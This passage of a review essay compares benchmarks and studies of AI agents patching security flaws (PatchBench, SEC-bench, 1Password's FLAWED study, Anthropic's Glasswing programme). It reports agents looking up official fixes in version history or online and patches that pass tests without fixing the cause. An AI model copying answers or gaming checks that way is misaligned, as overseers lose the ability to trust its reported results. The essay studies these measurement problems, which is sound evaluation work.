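On PatchBench, the most common failure was a guard that covered too little. It accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, and for 47 of Claude Code's 87. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex enlarged one array just before the point where it overflowed, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different arrays and crashed the program there. Gatti repeatedly saw a similar failure in *CVE-Bench*, a test on 20 known flaws, where an agent repaired one branch of the code and left the same flaw in another.

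Some patches prevented every known crash but changed the program's results. Assimp, a library for reading 3D models, had a loop that skipped invalid faces of a model without advancing a counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This stopped an overflow, but the library now returned a different number of faces in a different layout.

Other patches deleted the feature that crashed, much as GenProg's had. In nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, Buttercup removed the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. Deletion is sometimes right, for example when a program releases the same memory twice and the second release must be removed. Less often, an agent added a check so broad that the program rejected valid input.

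Unit tests miss many of these changes. When Shen and colleagues left out the comparison of final outputs and kept every other check, the average solved rate rose by 8.1 points. They then read all 18 Codex patches that only this comparison had rejected and found that every one was wrong. This is good evidence that the comparison catches real errors, at least for Codex.

Checking by hand, the researchers found that 7.1% of the Codex patches and 6.8% of the Atlantis patches that passed the full set of checks still left part of the bug's cause in place. For Codex, that is about nine of 126 patches, which lowers its fully correct patches to roughly 117 of 213, or 55%.

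### Remembered fixes

The high scores on SEC-bench may have another cause besides weak checks. Shen and colleagues measured how closely agents' patches resembled the developers' historical fixes. Their measure compares the added and removed code and the surrounding control flow and use of data, but ignores comments and the wording of messages. They set the threshold for flagging a patch as similar by comparing the measure with the judgements of three security researchers. In a separate set of 100 patches, the measure flagged none that the researchers considered different from the developers' fix.

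On average, 25% of the agents' patches on SEC-bench were above the threshold. The share was 11% when the same models received the vulnerable code in a prompt and could not explore the project. Shen and colleagues suggest that the wider context helps a model recall what it saw in training.

Agents may also match the official fix for reasons other than memorization. Many memory errors need only a short bounds check in an obvious place, so a competent agent may write almost the same lines as the developer without having seen them. An agent might also look up the answer. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) report in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* that SEC-bench leaves each project's full version history in place, where an agent can find the later fix. If some agents did this, part of the 25% comes from copying rather than memorization. Whatever the cause, resemblance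 to the official fix is weak evidence that the agent could repair a flaw nobody has fixed before.

On PatchBench, no tested agent had more than 1.4% of its patches score above the threshold. The altered code probably explains much of the drop, but the tasks are also harder, and about 40% of the patches changed none of the places that the reference fix changed. A wrong patch in the wrong function would score low whether or not the model had memorized anything.

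### Maintainers' tests and maintainers' decisions

Le and colleagues at Northwestern University used developers' tests as a stricter check. When experienced developers fix a flaw, they often add a test for it. Yu, Shi and colleagues point out in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) that such tests can contain information about the cause and the intended repair that ordinary checks lack. Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust and ran the developers' new tests on patches by three generations of Claude. The agents did not see these tests.

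| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The models score about the same on the existing tests. The newest model improved more on the developers' tests than on stopping crashes, but a third of its patches that stopped the crash still failed the developers' tests.

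A patch that fails these tests may still protect the program from attack. PHP's range function, which produces a list of values between two limits, crashed when it received a number and an empty array. The developers corrected how the function sorts its inputs by type. Le and colleagues describe a more defensive patch that makes the function raise an error whenever either input is not text. This stops the crash and passes PHP's old tests, but it also rejects a call with the number 9.9 and the text "0", which PHP is supposed to accept. The defensive patch doesn't help an attacker, but it would break programs that rely on such calls. A developer's test can also be too narrow and reject a sound alternative patch. Le and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as a lower bound on the quality of the patches.

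The other comparison concerns ordinary software bugs and uses human judgement. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of past issues in Python projects that accepts a fix if it passes the project's tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would merge each one into the project, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written it.

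Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided the AI merge rates by that figure, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

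Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so METR's result measures acceptability more than correctness. The agents also could not respond to comments, as human contributors normally can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark flawed. The study is therefore better evidence of what test scores leave out than of how current agents perform.

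### Hard tasks, a hidden reference fix and the prompt

PatchBench excludes, by design, flaws that an agent can locate from the crash report. In SEC-bench, developers made the repair outside the call stack in 92 of 300 tasks, so PatchBench draws on roughly the hardest third of such flaws. Some of its alterations also insert confusing code, which real projects contain only by accident. The 39% error rate among Codex's passing patches therefore should not be applied to every flaw a security team meets. Still, this selection is not the only reason that passing patches turn out to be wrong. Le and colleagues did not select for distance from the crash, and a third of Claude Opus 4.7's crash-stopping patches still failed their stricter test.

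A more practical objection is that a flaw that still needs fixing has no reference fix. An overseer can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, but the correct repair may need to change the output. In the mruby case it has to, because the old program silently gave wrong answers to some inputs. The comparison would show that the two versions differ, but not which one was right.

The other checks are easier to reproduce. Of the 207 Codex patches that stopped the original crash, about 90 (43%) were bad, counting the nine that Shen and colleagues found by hand. An overseer who used every check except the comparison of outputs would have accepted 144 patches, about 27 of them (19%) bad. In practice she would do somewhat worse, because the researchers also used the reference fix to sort the fuzzer's inputs. But twenty minutes of fuzzing and the project's unit tests would still remove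 most of the bad patches before anyone had to read them.

The scores also depend on what the agent knows about the project. Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 with and without instructions for building and testing each program. For bugs in C and C++, the instructions raised the share of crashes stopped from 72% to 92%, a difference of five bugs out of 25 in a single run. There was no such gain in Go, where projects build in a standard way. In Go, a readable proof of concept raised the share from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the pass rate on the developers' tests, which are a stronger check, rose by only 6.5 points.

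Errors in the test set-up can raise or lower a score. One agent with web access found the official fix online and followed it. Another wrote a correct patch, but the grading program recorded a failure because the agent had added its own test, which clashed with the developers' test file. Such clashes affected about 32% of cases in one full run, before the researchers changed the procedure. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, advises buyers of repair tools to ask vendors what the prompt contained, whether the agent had internet access, and how they counted timeouts.

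PatchBench disabled web search and gave every agent the same build commands, so comparisons between its agents are more reliable than comparisons with scores from other benchmarks. But it ran all models at medium reasoning effort, and a higher setting might have raised the scores.

### Newer models

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest models in the PatchBench test, already have successors. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these successors in November on 250 tasks in eight programming languages. The agents had to find the planted flaws as well as fix them, with only a description of the program and the threats it faced. Their patches had to block the attacks and preserve the program's functions. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of attempts, Gemini 4 Argon in 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra in 64.2%. Twenty of the tasks went unsolved by any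 agent.

These scores are higher than the best on PatchBench, even though the agents had more to do. But the flaws were different, and the researchers hadn't selected them for distance from a crash. The results show that current agents can often complete both stages. They don't show whether the gap between passing and correct patches has narrowed, because they don't include how many of the failed patches would have passed a weaker check.

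Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but an overseer benefits from the extra attempts only if she can tell which patch is correct. If she has no good way to check, consistency may matter more. GPT-6 Astra was slightly more consistent, solving 138 tasks in all four attempts, compared with 132 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) also compares patched programs with the maintainers' fix on hidden inputs. The top model, Wonder, scored 80.4%, but that figure combines patching with a separate test in which models produce inputs that crash a program. Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, so some low scores may reflect a model's safety restrictions more than its skill.

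Success also varies with the kind of flaw. *SIExBench* (2026) covers code that exposes sensitive information, a fault that usually causes no crash. Four newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fixed 36.0% to 40.4% of its cases. In the benchmark's main test, which used older models, agents found it harder to remove the exposure than to keep the program working. The best agents on PatchBench had the opposite difficulty. Codex, for example, passed the security checks in 81.7% of tasks and the checks on normal behaviour in 70.9%.

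## 1Password's six vulnerabilities: how a wrong diagnosis affects the fix

The agents in PatchBench received a crash report but no diagnosis. In practice, whoever triages a flaw often also passes on a view of the cause and perhaps of the right repair. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested how the quality of that information affects the patch by giving two AI models correct guidance, wrong guidance or none. Wrong guidance worsened the patches much more than correct guidance improved them, but most patches fell short even when the guidance was correct.

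Off-by-1 Labs, a research group at 1Password, published the paper in August 2026. 1Password sells password managers and other security products. Its web page *Off-by-1 Labs* shows the results next to links to product demonstrations, so the company benefits commercially from the attention.

### Six flaws and 6,480 patches

The flaws were in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, Spring AI (a Java toolkit for building AI applications) and ActiveMQ. Claude had found the ActiveMQ flaw in ten minutes. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, and their average severity was 9.1 out of 10. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the researchers chose recent, severe flaws because defenders are most likely to turn to AI for urgent ones, and a model may remember the fix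 for an older one. They also required that the official fix change several files, functions or code paths.

The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in three environments. The agent either wrote a patch in one go, revised it using an automatic validator, or explored the program freely. Nine prompt templates varied the style, detail and accuracy of the information. For each flaw, each model wrote 20 patches per combination of environment and template, or 540 patches. The total across both models and all six flaws was 6,480. They excluded 400 attempts in which the agent seemed to have looked up the official fix.

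Nobody could review the remaining 6,080 patches by hand, so the models graded them. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model also graded it, and the researchers averaged the two results. They used the official fix as the standard and reviewed some of the disagreements themselves. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the full breakdown.

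| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and changed nothing else (a clean fix) | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open | 49.3% |
| Closed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

The last three rows make up the 53.9% that 1Password counts as failures, apart from rounding. Nearly all of these patches left at least one route to the flaw open. In the second row, some patches rejected valid input as well as malicious input. Others replaced a list of what the program permits with a list of what it forbids, which lets through anything not on the list.

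1Password says the researchers had expected a success rate above 67%, so their prediction failed badly. But according to the August paper, they had expected more than 30% of patches to leave the flaw open or add a new one, and that prediction was right.

1Password also reports that clean-fix rates varied considerably between the six flaws. Thousands of patches give a precise average for these six, but six is a very small sample of the complex flaws a security team might meet, and a different six could have produced a quite different average.

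### Correct, missing and wrong guidance

According to 1Password, 31% of patches were clean when the prompt contained vetted, correct guidance, and 15% were clean when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the direction of the fix. The two figures probably measure different things. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports 15.2% from the August paper as a "fix-success" rate. Correct guidance scored 65.0% on that measure, which seems to include patches that closed the flaw but changed other behaviour. *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」* (Yamashita [山下], 2026), an article about the revised paper, gives lower figures for clean fixes.

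| Guidance in the prompt | Fix success | Clean fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% |

Wrong guidance cut the success rate by about 70% on both measures, compared with no guidance. The similarity between the two drops suggests that 31% should be compared with 7.4% rather than 15%. With either figure, wrong guidance cut the rate of clean fixes by more than half.

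Even with correct guidance, 69% of patches were not clean, so better triage alone would not have solved the problem. Compared with no guidance, correct guidance raised the clean-fix rate by about 6 percentage points, and wrong guidance lowered it by about 17. A triager who is unsure of the cause may therefore do better to leave it out. Passing on a diagnosis raises the expected clean-fix rate only if the diagnosis has at least a 73% chance of being right (about 71% for the fix-success rate). These thresholds are rough because they come from six flaws and from errors that the researchers made up, but they fit 1Password's advice, reported by Underhill, not to give a model guidance that may be wrong.

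Underhill and Yamashita both report that agents sometimes followed a mistaken instruction even when the results of their own tool calls contradicted it. More tests would not have helped in those cases, because the agents already had the evidence and did not act on it.

The most detailed prompts also raised fix success from 51.8% to 76.3%, according to Underhill, though they did little to reduce the number of new vulnerabilities. Detail may help partly because an agent with little information focuses on the example it is given. The agents often closed the route that the proof of concept used but missed a parallel route to the same flaw, or overlooked related code in another file.

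The experiment measures how a wrong diagnosis affects a patch, but not how often a real triage stage would get the diagnosis wrong. A patching score obtained with expert guidance will overstate how well a pipeline performs when an agent does the diagnosing. If that agent were right 80% of the time, and its mistakes were as misleading as the researchers' wrong diagnoses, the rate of clean fixes would fall from 31% to about 26%.

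### A filter in front of an unsafe evaluator

The Spring AI flaw shows how a patch can block a known attack without fixing its cause. Spring AI used an evaluator, a component that runs short expressions written in a small programming language. Text from an outside user could reach it, so an attacker could send an expression that ran commands on the server.

Both models often repaired this by escaping certain characters in the user's text so that the evaluator would treat them as ordinary text. This may stop the malicious text in the proof of concept, but the evaluator can still run dangerous expressions, and an attacker may find one that gets past the filter. A correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted version that cannot run such expressions, whatever the user types. Apache's first repair of ActiveMQ had a similar weakness.

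1Password calls such patches fragile. They made up more than a third of the patches that closed the flaw, and graders could still count them as clean under 1Password's scheme. The 26.0% therefore includes patches that a careful reviewer might reject. 1Password reports on its web page that 17% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly. In an email to Underhill, Hoodlet gave 17% as the share of *clean* patches that dealt with the root cause, which would be about 4% of all patches. The web page is probably right, because Underhill reports that 37.5% of the patches in the 26.0% were fragile, which leaves about 16% of all patches.

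### Were the conditions too harsh?

Some news coverage applied the results to AI patching in general. CyberScoop's headline, for example, was *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, although the article says that the researchers chose complex flaws and did not test the strongest models of the time. Both companies have since released several newer generations of models.

Trail of Bits published a critical review in September. According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. An agent that applies the fix it was given has arguably done its job. The review raises a good objection to using the 26.0% as a measure of the models' ability, because the researchers decided how many prompts would be misleading.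 The objection is weaker against the comparison between right and wrong guidance, because that comparison depends on giving some agents bad instructions.

Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied. It acknowledges that blocking one exploit is not a full repair. If 86% is typical of the whole set, only about 30% of the patches that blocked the exploit were clean by 1Password's grading.

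Trail of Bits has a stake in the argument. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a partnership with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software, and Mierczuk and colleagues had criticised two patches from that project. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that Trail of Bits was the most recent former employer of Mierczuk and both colleagues. Hussain, who also used to work there, separately complains that their paper cites only 19 sources, mostly corporate blog posts, and leaves out obvious earlier work such as Meta's AutoPatchBench. Hussain also objects that the paper's "peer review" was a reading by three people from the industry.

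### Errors in the grading

The test conditions may have made the models look worse than they are, but some of the grading errors made them look better. The harshest critique, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), accuses the company of bad faith. Its most useful points come from the later pages of 1Password's own paper. The automatic grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time.

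The graders' clearest errors concern Copy Fail, the Linux flaw that lets an ordinary user gain full control of a machine. The official fix contained an off-by-one error, which the kernel's developers later corrected, but the graders used the faulty version as their standard. Of 783 patches for Copy Fail, 248 reintroduced the same error, and the graders caught it in 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that added a new flaw from 4.5% to about 8%. In Chrome, around 40% of the patches that took the correct general approach moved the flaw to another part of the code instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of these as clean.

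Teams that plan to have one model check another's work will get little protection from a second reviewer if both reviewers rely on the same faulty reference. Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that automated review will be necessary, preferably by a different tool from the one that wrote the code, and that the human check might often be a look at the tool's verdict. In this study, a second model graded every patch, but the two graders still missed about 90% of the Copy Fail mistakes.

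The grading errors make the exact percentages doubtful, but they probably don't explain the effect of wrong guidance. Even flyingpenguin accepts that effect, arguing that a gap of about 50 points in fix success is too large to come from grading errors. The errors could have produced that gap only if the graders were far harsher on patches that followed wrong guidance than on equally good patches that did not.

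No engineers attempted the same repairs, so it is also unclear how 26.0% compares with human work. The kernel developers' first fix for Copy Fail was faulty, and ActiveMQ's first fix needed two more repairs. Mierczuk and colleagues thought developers would have a good chance of noticing wrong guidance, but did not test this.

### The October revision and Anthropic's reply

1Password revised its account on 26 October, and Hoodlet did not write the changes. 1Password retitled both the post and the paper to specify "complex, novel vulnerabilities". The overall percentages stayed the same, but the post now says that default settings, cost limits and possibly incorrect guidance may have held the agents back. The August version had claimed that models which excel at discovering many kinds of flaws can patch only a narrow subset. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, quoted that claim,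 but the revised post omits it. The experiment could not have supported the comparison, because the agents never had to find a flaw.

The patches were cheap to write. An attempt with validation cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8, so at a 26.0% success rate a clean patch costs roughly $8 to $11. Identifying the clean patch costs more. Wheeler quotes the paper's argument that a reviewer who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written a correct one. Practitioners who commented for SANS were more hopeful. One reported excellent results when a skilled person tests each patch, points out its faults and has the model try again.

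Anthropic, whose model was one of the two tested, told 1Password that patch generation had outpaced verification. It recommended checking patches by running the code instead of reading it, with human experts still doing the final review given models' current abilities. This would address part of the problem. For instance, running the patched kernel code at the limit of its permitted range might have exposed the off-by-one error that the graders missed.

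Which attack the tester runs matters just as much. Rerunning the original attack might not expose the gap in a Spring AI filter, but a new attack could, like the ones Iranmanesh and colleagues' attacking agent tried. If the tester and the repairer both rely on a wrong diagnosis to decide which routes to try, it can mislead them both, so the tester should work out the cause independently.

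## Anthropic's disclosure programme: many valid findings, few completed fixes

Verification is also a bottleneck in Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in open-source software, because its models find flaws much faster than people can check, report and fix them. By 2 November 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and maintainers had fixed 629. These figures are much better evidence of a shortage of human time than of AI being unable to fix flaws, which is how they are commonly read.

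The scans are part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. About 50 partners received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because attackers could misuse it. The partners search their own software, and outsiders see little of what they find. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and the public counts cover only these scans.

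### From candidate to fix

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude finds, before anyone has checked it. Some candidates go to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates straight to the maintainers without outside review, often at their request.

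The maintainers decide whether the flaw matters and release a fix. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a report includes a suggested patch if Anthropic's tools have produced one. Maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details. For reports sent from January 2027 onward, the deadline falls to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest.

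Anthropic (2026) publishes the counts on a dashboard. These are the figures for 2 November.

| Step | Findings | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | |
| All reports, to 680 projects | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
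| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of reports |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 12% of reports |

The 94.2% precision applies only to the candidates that the firms reviewed. These are not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritises flaws that look high or critical in severity, so precision among the other 31,590 could be higher or lower. The rate also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. A correctly confirmed finding can therefore be of no use to the maintainer.

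The 94.2% figure also does not measure the precision of the reports that maintainers receive, because 63% of those reports skipped the outside review. The firms have confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic has reported after review. Some of these are already known, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report.

An acknowledgement means only that a maintainer has replied. A patch counts once the maintainers have released it, even if few users have installed it. Nobody has published a check of whether the 629 patches are complete. The 12% is the share of reports with a known fix so far, not the success rate of attempted fixes.

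The 629 patches amount to 1.7% of the 37,966 candidates. This rate is low partly because Anthropic had not reported 87% of the candidates to anyone who could fix them.

### Real flaws with inflated severity

Claude is much better at judging whether a flaw is real than how serious it is. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 of them (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Almost a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated.

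Anthropic then applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings with those ratings and predicted nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The prediction assumes that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones, which nobody had tested.

Maintainers gave even lower ratings. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, used Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers therefore lowered at least 40% of these findings from high or critical to a lower category. This sample is also selective, because maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory.

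Agreement looks much higher in the newer figures. Anthropic's November dashboard compares Claude's ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings, and 88.0% match exactly. Claude had rated 1,430 of these findings high or critical, and the firms put 1,373 of those (96%) in one of the same two categories, compared with 62.4% in May.

Claude may have improved, but part of the change probably comes from how findings are selected for the comparison. The comparison covers only reviewed findings in the ledger, so it leaves out most false alarms. Anthropic also reports the most serious flaws first, so a finding that a firm has downgraded is less likely to be included. Even in this favourable sample, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings. They also raised to high or critical 38 of the 438 findings that Claude had rated medium or low, which a team reviewing only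 Claude's top-rated findings would have missed.

Claude and maintainers disagree about how serious a flaw is partly because many projects, like Apache POI, have their own rules for this, which Claude does not see when it rates a flaw. Garrity suspects that Claude makes a generic judgement and might do better with instructions from an expert. He can't test this because the ledger leaves out the measurements behind each rating.

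Anthropic's programme uses the model's severity ratings to help decide which candidates people review first, although these ratings are among the model's weaker judgements and human review is the programme's scarcest resource.

### Five reports and one vulnerability

The project behind curl, the data-transfer tool, had a similar experience on a small scale, described in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). Its lead developer was due to receive access to Mythos Preview, but after several weeks of delay someone else ran the scan for him. The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

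The same report described about twenty other bugs, without calling them vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false alarms. Claude was evidently better at spotting defects in curl than at deciding which ones threatened security. Five findings are too few for a reliable rate, though, and curl was a hard target because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so most of the easily found bugs were already fixed.

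The scan also missed flaws, which precision does not measure. A later curl release fixed 18 vulnerabilities that a community effort found after the scan, including one that had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

In the autumn, curl received 45 more reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published, it had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had yet to judge nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). These reports came through OSS Scanner, which Anthropic opened in October for projects willing to receive findings without human review. Curl's results suggest that the 94.2% figure may not apply to unreviewed reports, at least if maintainers decide what counts as a vulnerability.

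### Disputed counts

VulnCheck also reports that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between September and November while adding nearly 12,000 findings, and calls the numbers damning. The 15 comes from the ledger, where entries marked "fixed" rose from 202 to 217. The dashboard's broader count of patches that maintainers have released rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sources and found that VulnCheck had copied its figures correctly but had drawn some conclusions that did not follow. The 217 are a subset of the 629. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, which may be why the ledger lags. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject, as Cornelißen points out, and so does Anthropic.

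The two companies also mean different things by "duplicate". The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November. VulnCheck takes the increase as a sign that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic, however, defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of its own. It counts a finding that repeats a publicly known issue as withdrawn, and there were 419 withdrawals, some for clerical reasons. VulnCheck's worry about delay is still reasonable, because in September Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

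In November, Anthropic lowered its counts of all reports, unreviewed reports and acknowledgements after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates. The count of unreviewed reports fell from nearly 5,000 in October to 3,225 on the November dashboard. If the correction accounts for the difference, about a third of the unreviewed reports in October were duplicates or findings that Anthropic later withdrew. Maintainers would have had to spend time on them, but they don't affect the 94.2%, which covers only the findings that the firms reviewed.

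The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy about the data" because maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and he criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic keeps the details private so that attackers can't use them before a fix exists. For each finding in the ledger, it publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint of the report, so that anyone can check that Anthropic hasn't changed the report by the time it is released. The hash doesn't prove that the flaw was real or serious. Outsiders still cannot check most of the findings behind the 94.2%, and the firms that reviewed them work with Anthropic.

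### Why maintainers have fixed so few

Anthropic's programme doesn't measure how well AI writes patches. Maintainers write or approve the fixes, and Anthropic does not publish how many of its suggested patches they accepted or had to rewrite. Even so, it's easy to read a headline such as *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), which is typical of the coverage, as a verdict on that ability. In the article, Poireault gives slow human triage as a possible reason for the gap between findings and fixes.

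As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said the number was low because most of the reports were still within the 90-day window, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded.

The first reason was a good one in May, but it explains less now. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws in that first group, they would cover only 39% of it, more than five months later. Some of those reports were probably duplicates or not worth fixing, but most of the 1,596 had no known patch well after the window had closed.

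The number of uncounted fixes is harder to estimate. Anthropic uses Claude to look for patches that projects released without an advisory, but this search may miss some. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs, the standard public identifiers for software flaws, to Anthropic's discoveries, while the dashboard lists 230. Anthropic's records may therefore be incomplete, although VulnCheck's total may include discoveries from outside the programme.

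There is strong evidence of overload at both ends of the process. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) estimated that processing the existing candidates would take 2.4 years at the pace so far. The queue has grown since then. Between May and November, the models added about 15,000 candidates, while Anthropic's total reports rose by about 3,500.

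Sending more reports might not produce more fixes, because maintainers are short of time as well. Several have asked Anthropic to slow down so they can design patches. Curl's maintainers took a summer break after what Stenberg (2026) called four months of "huge pressure", and they postponed a release by two weeks to deal with any backlog. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly instead of through its private channel.

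OSS Scanner relieves the shortage of reviewers at Anthropic by passing the reviewers' work to project maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle, and it recommends the service only to projects that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. At other projects, delivering reports faster would mostly add to the backlog.

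Still, a shortage of maintainers and weak AI patches partly overlap as explanations. If the suggested patches were reliably correct, maintainers could check and merge them quickly, and the same number of people could fix more flaws. Stenberg writes that AI tools can often suggest a patch, but that it usually isn't a complete fix. This agrees with PatchBench, where many patches that stopped a crash were wrong. The low number of fixes in Anthropic's programme adds little to that evidence, because nobody knows how many of the 4,458 reports without a known patch maintainers have tried to fix.

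### Organisations that fix their own code

People fix reported vulnerabilities much faster when they own the code and have staff to work on it. Anthropic sells companies a tool called Claude Security, which scans their code and suggests fixes. In the tool's first three weeks, according to Anthropic's May update, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. At that point, Anthropic knew of only 97 patches from its open-source scans. The companies could patch their own code without reporting flaws to another organisation and waiting for volunteers to respond.

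The Firefox browser is open-source too, but its developer, Mozilla, has a paid security team. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two sides handled the volume of findings in an earlier collaboration. Claude Opus 4.6 found its first flaw in Firefox after twenty minutes. By the time three Anthropic researchers had validated it and filed a report, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

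Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each crash. Of the 112 reports it received, 22 were vulnerabilities. Mozilla had the staff to sort through the reports, and it fixed most of the reported problems in the next release. Its engineers said that small test cases, detailed proofs of concept and suggested patches helped them trust the reports, but Mozilla still wrote its own fixes for the vulnerabilities.

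These comparisons measure speed, not correctness. Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws its customers found in total, so the 2,100 patches can't be turned into a success rate. It also doesn't say how many of the patches would pass a test as strict as PatchBench's. Companies may have started with the easiest repairs.

A much smaller programme suggests that open-source projects can also keep up if they receive fewer, better-checked reports. Cornelißen's own service, KIberschutz, uses AI to look for flaws in open-source software, and someone verifies each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. By his count, it has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and 80% of the findings now have fixes. He has an interest in reporting a high figure, and the projects may not be comparable with the 680 in Anthropic's programme. But they received an average of eight reports each,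 close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so checking reports first may matter more than limiting their number.

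## BountyBench: agents that fix better than they find

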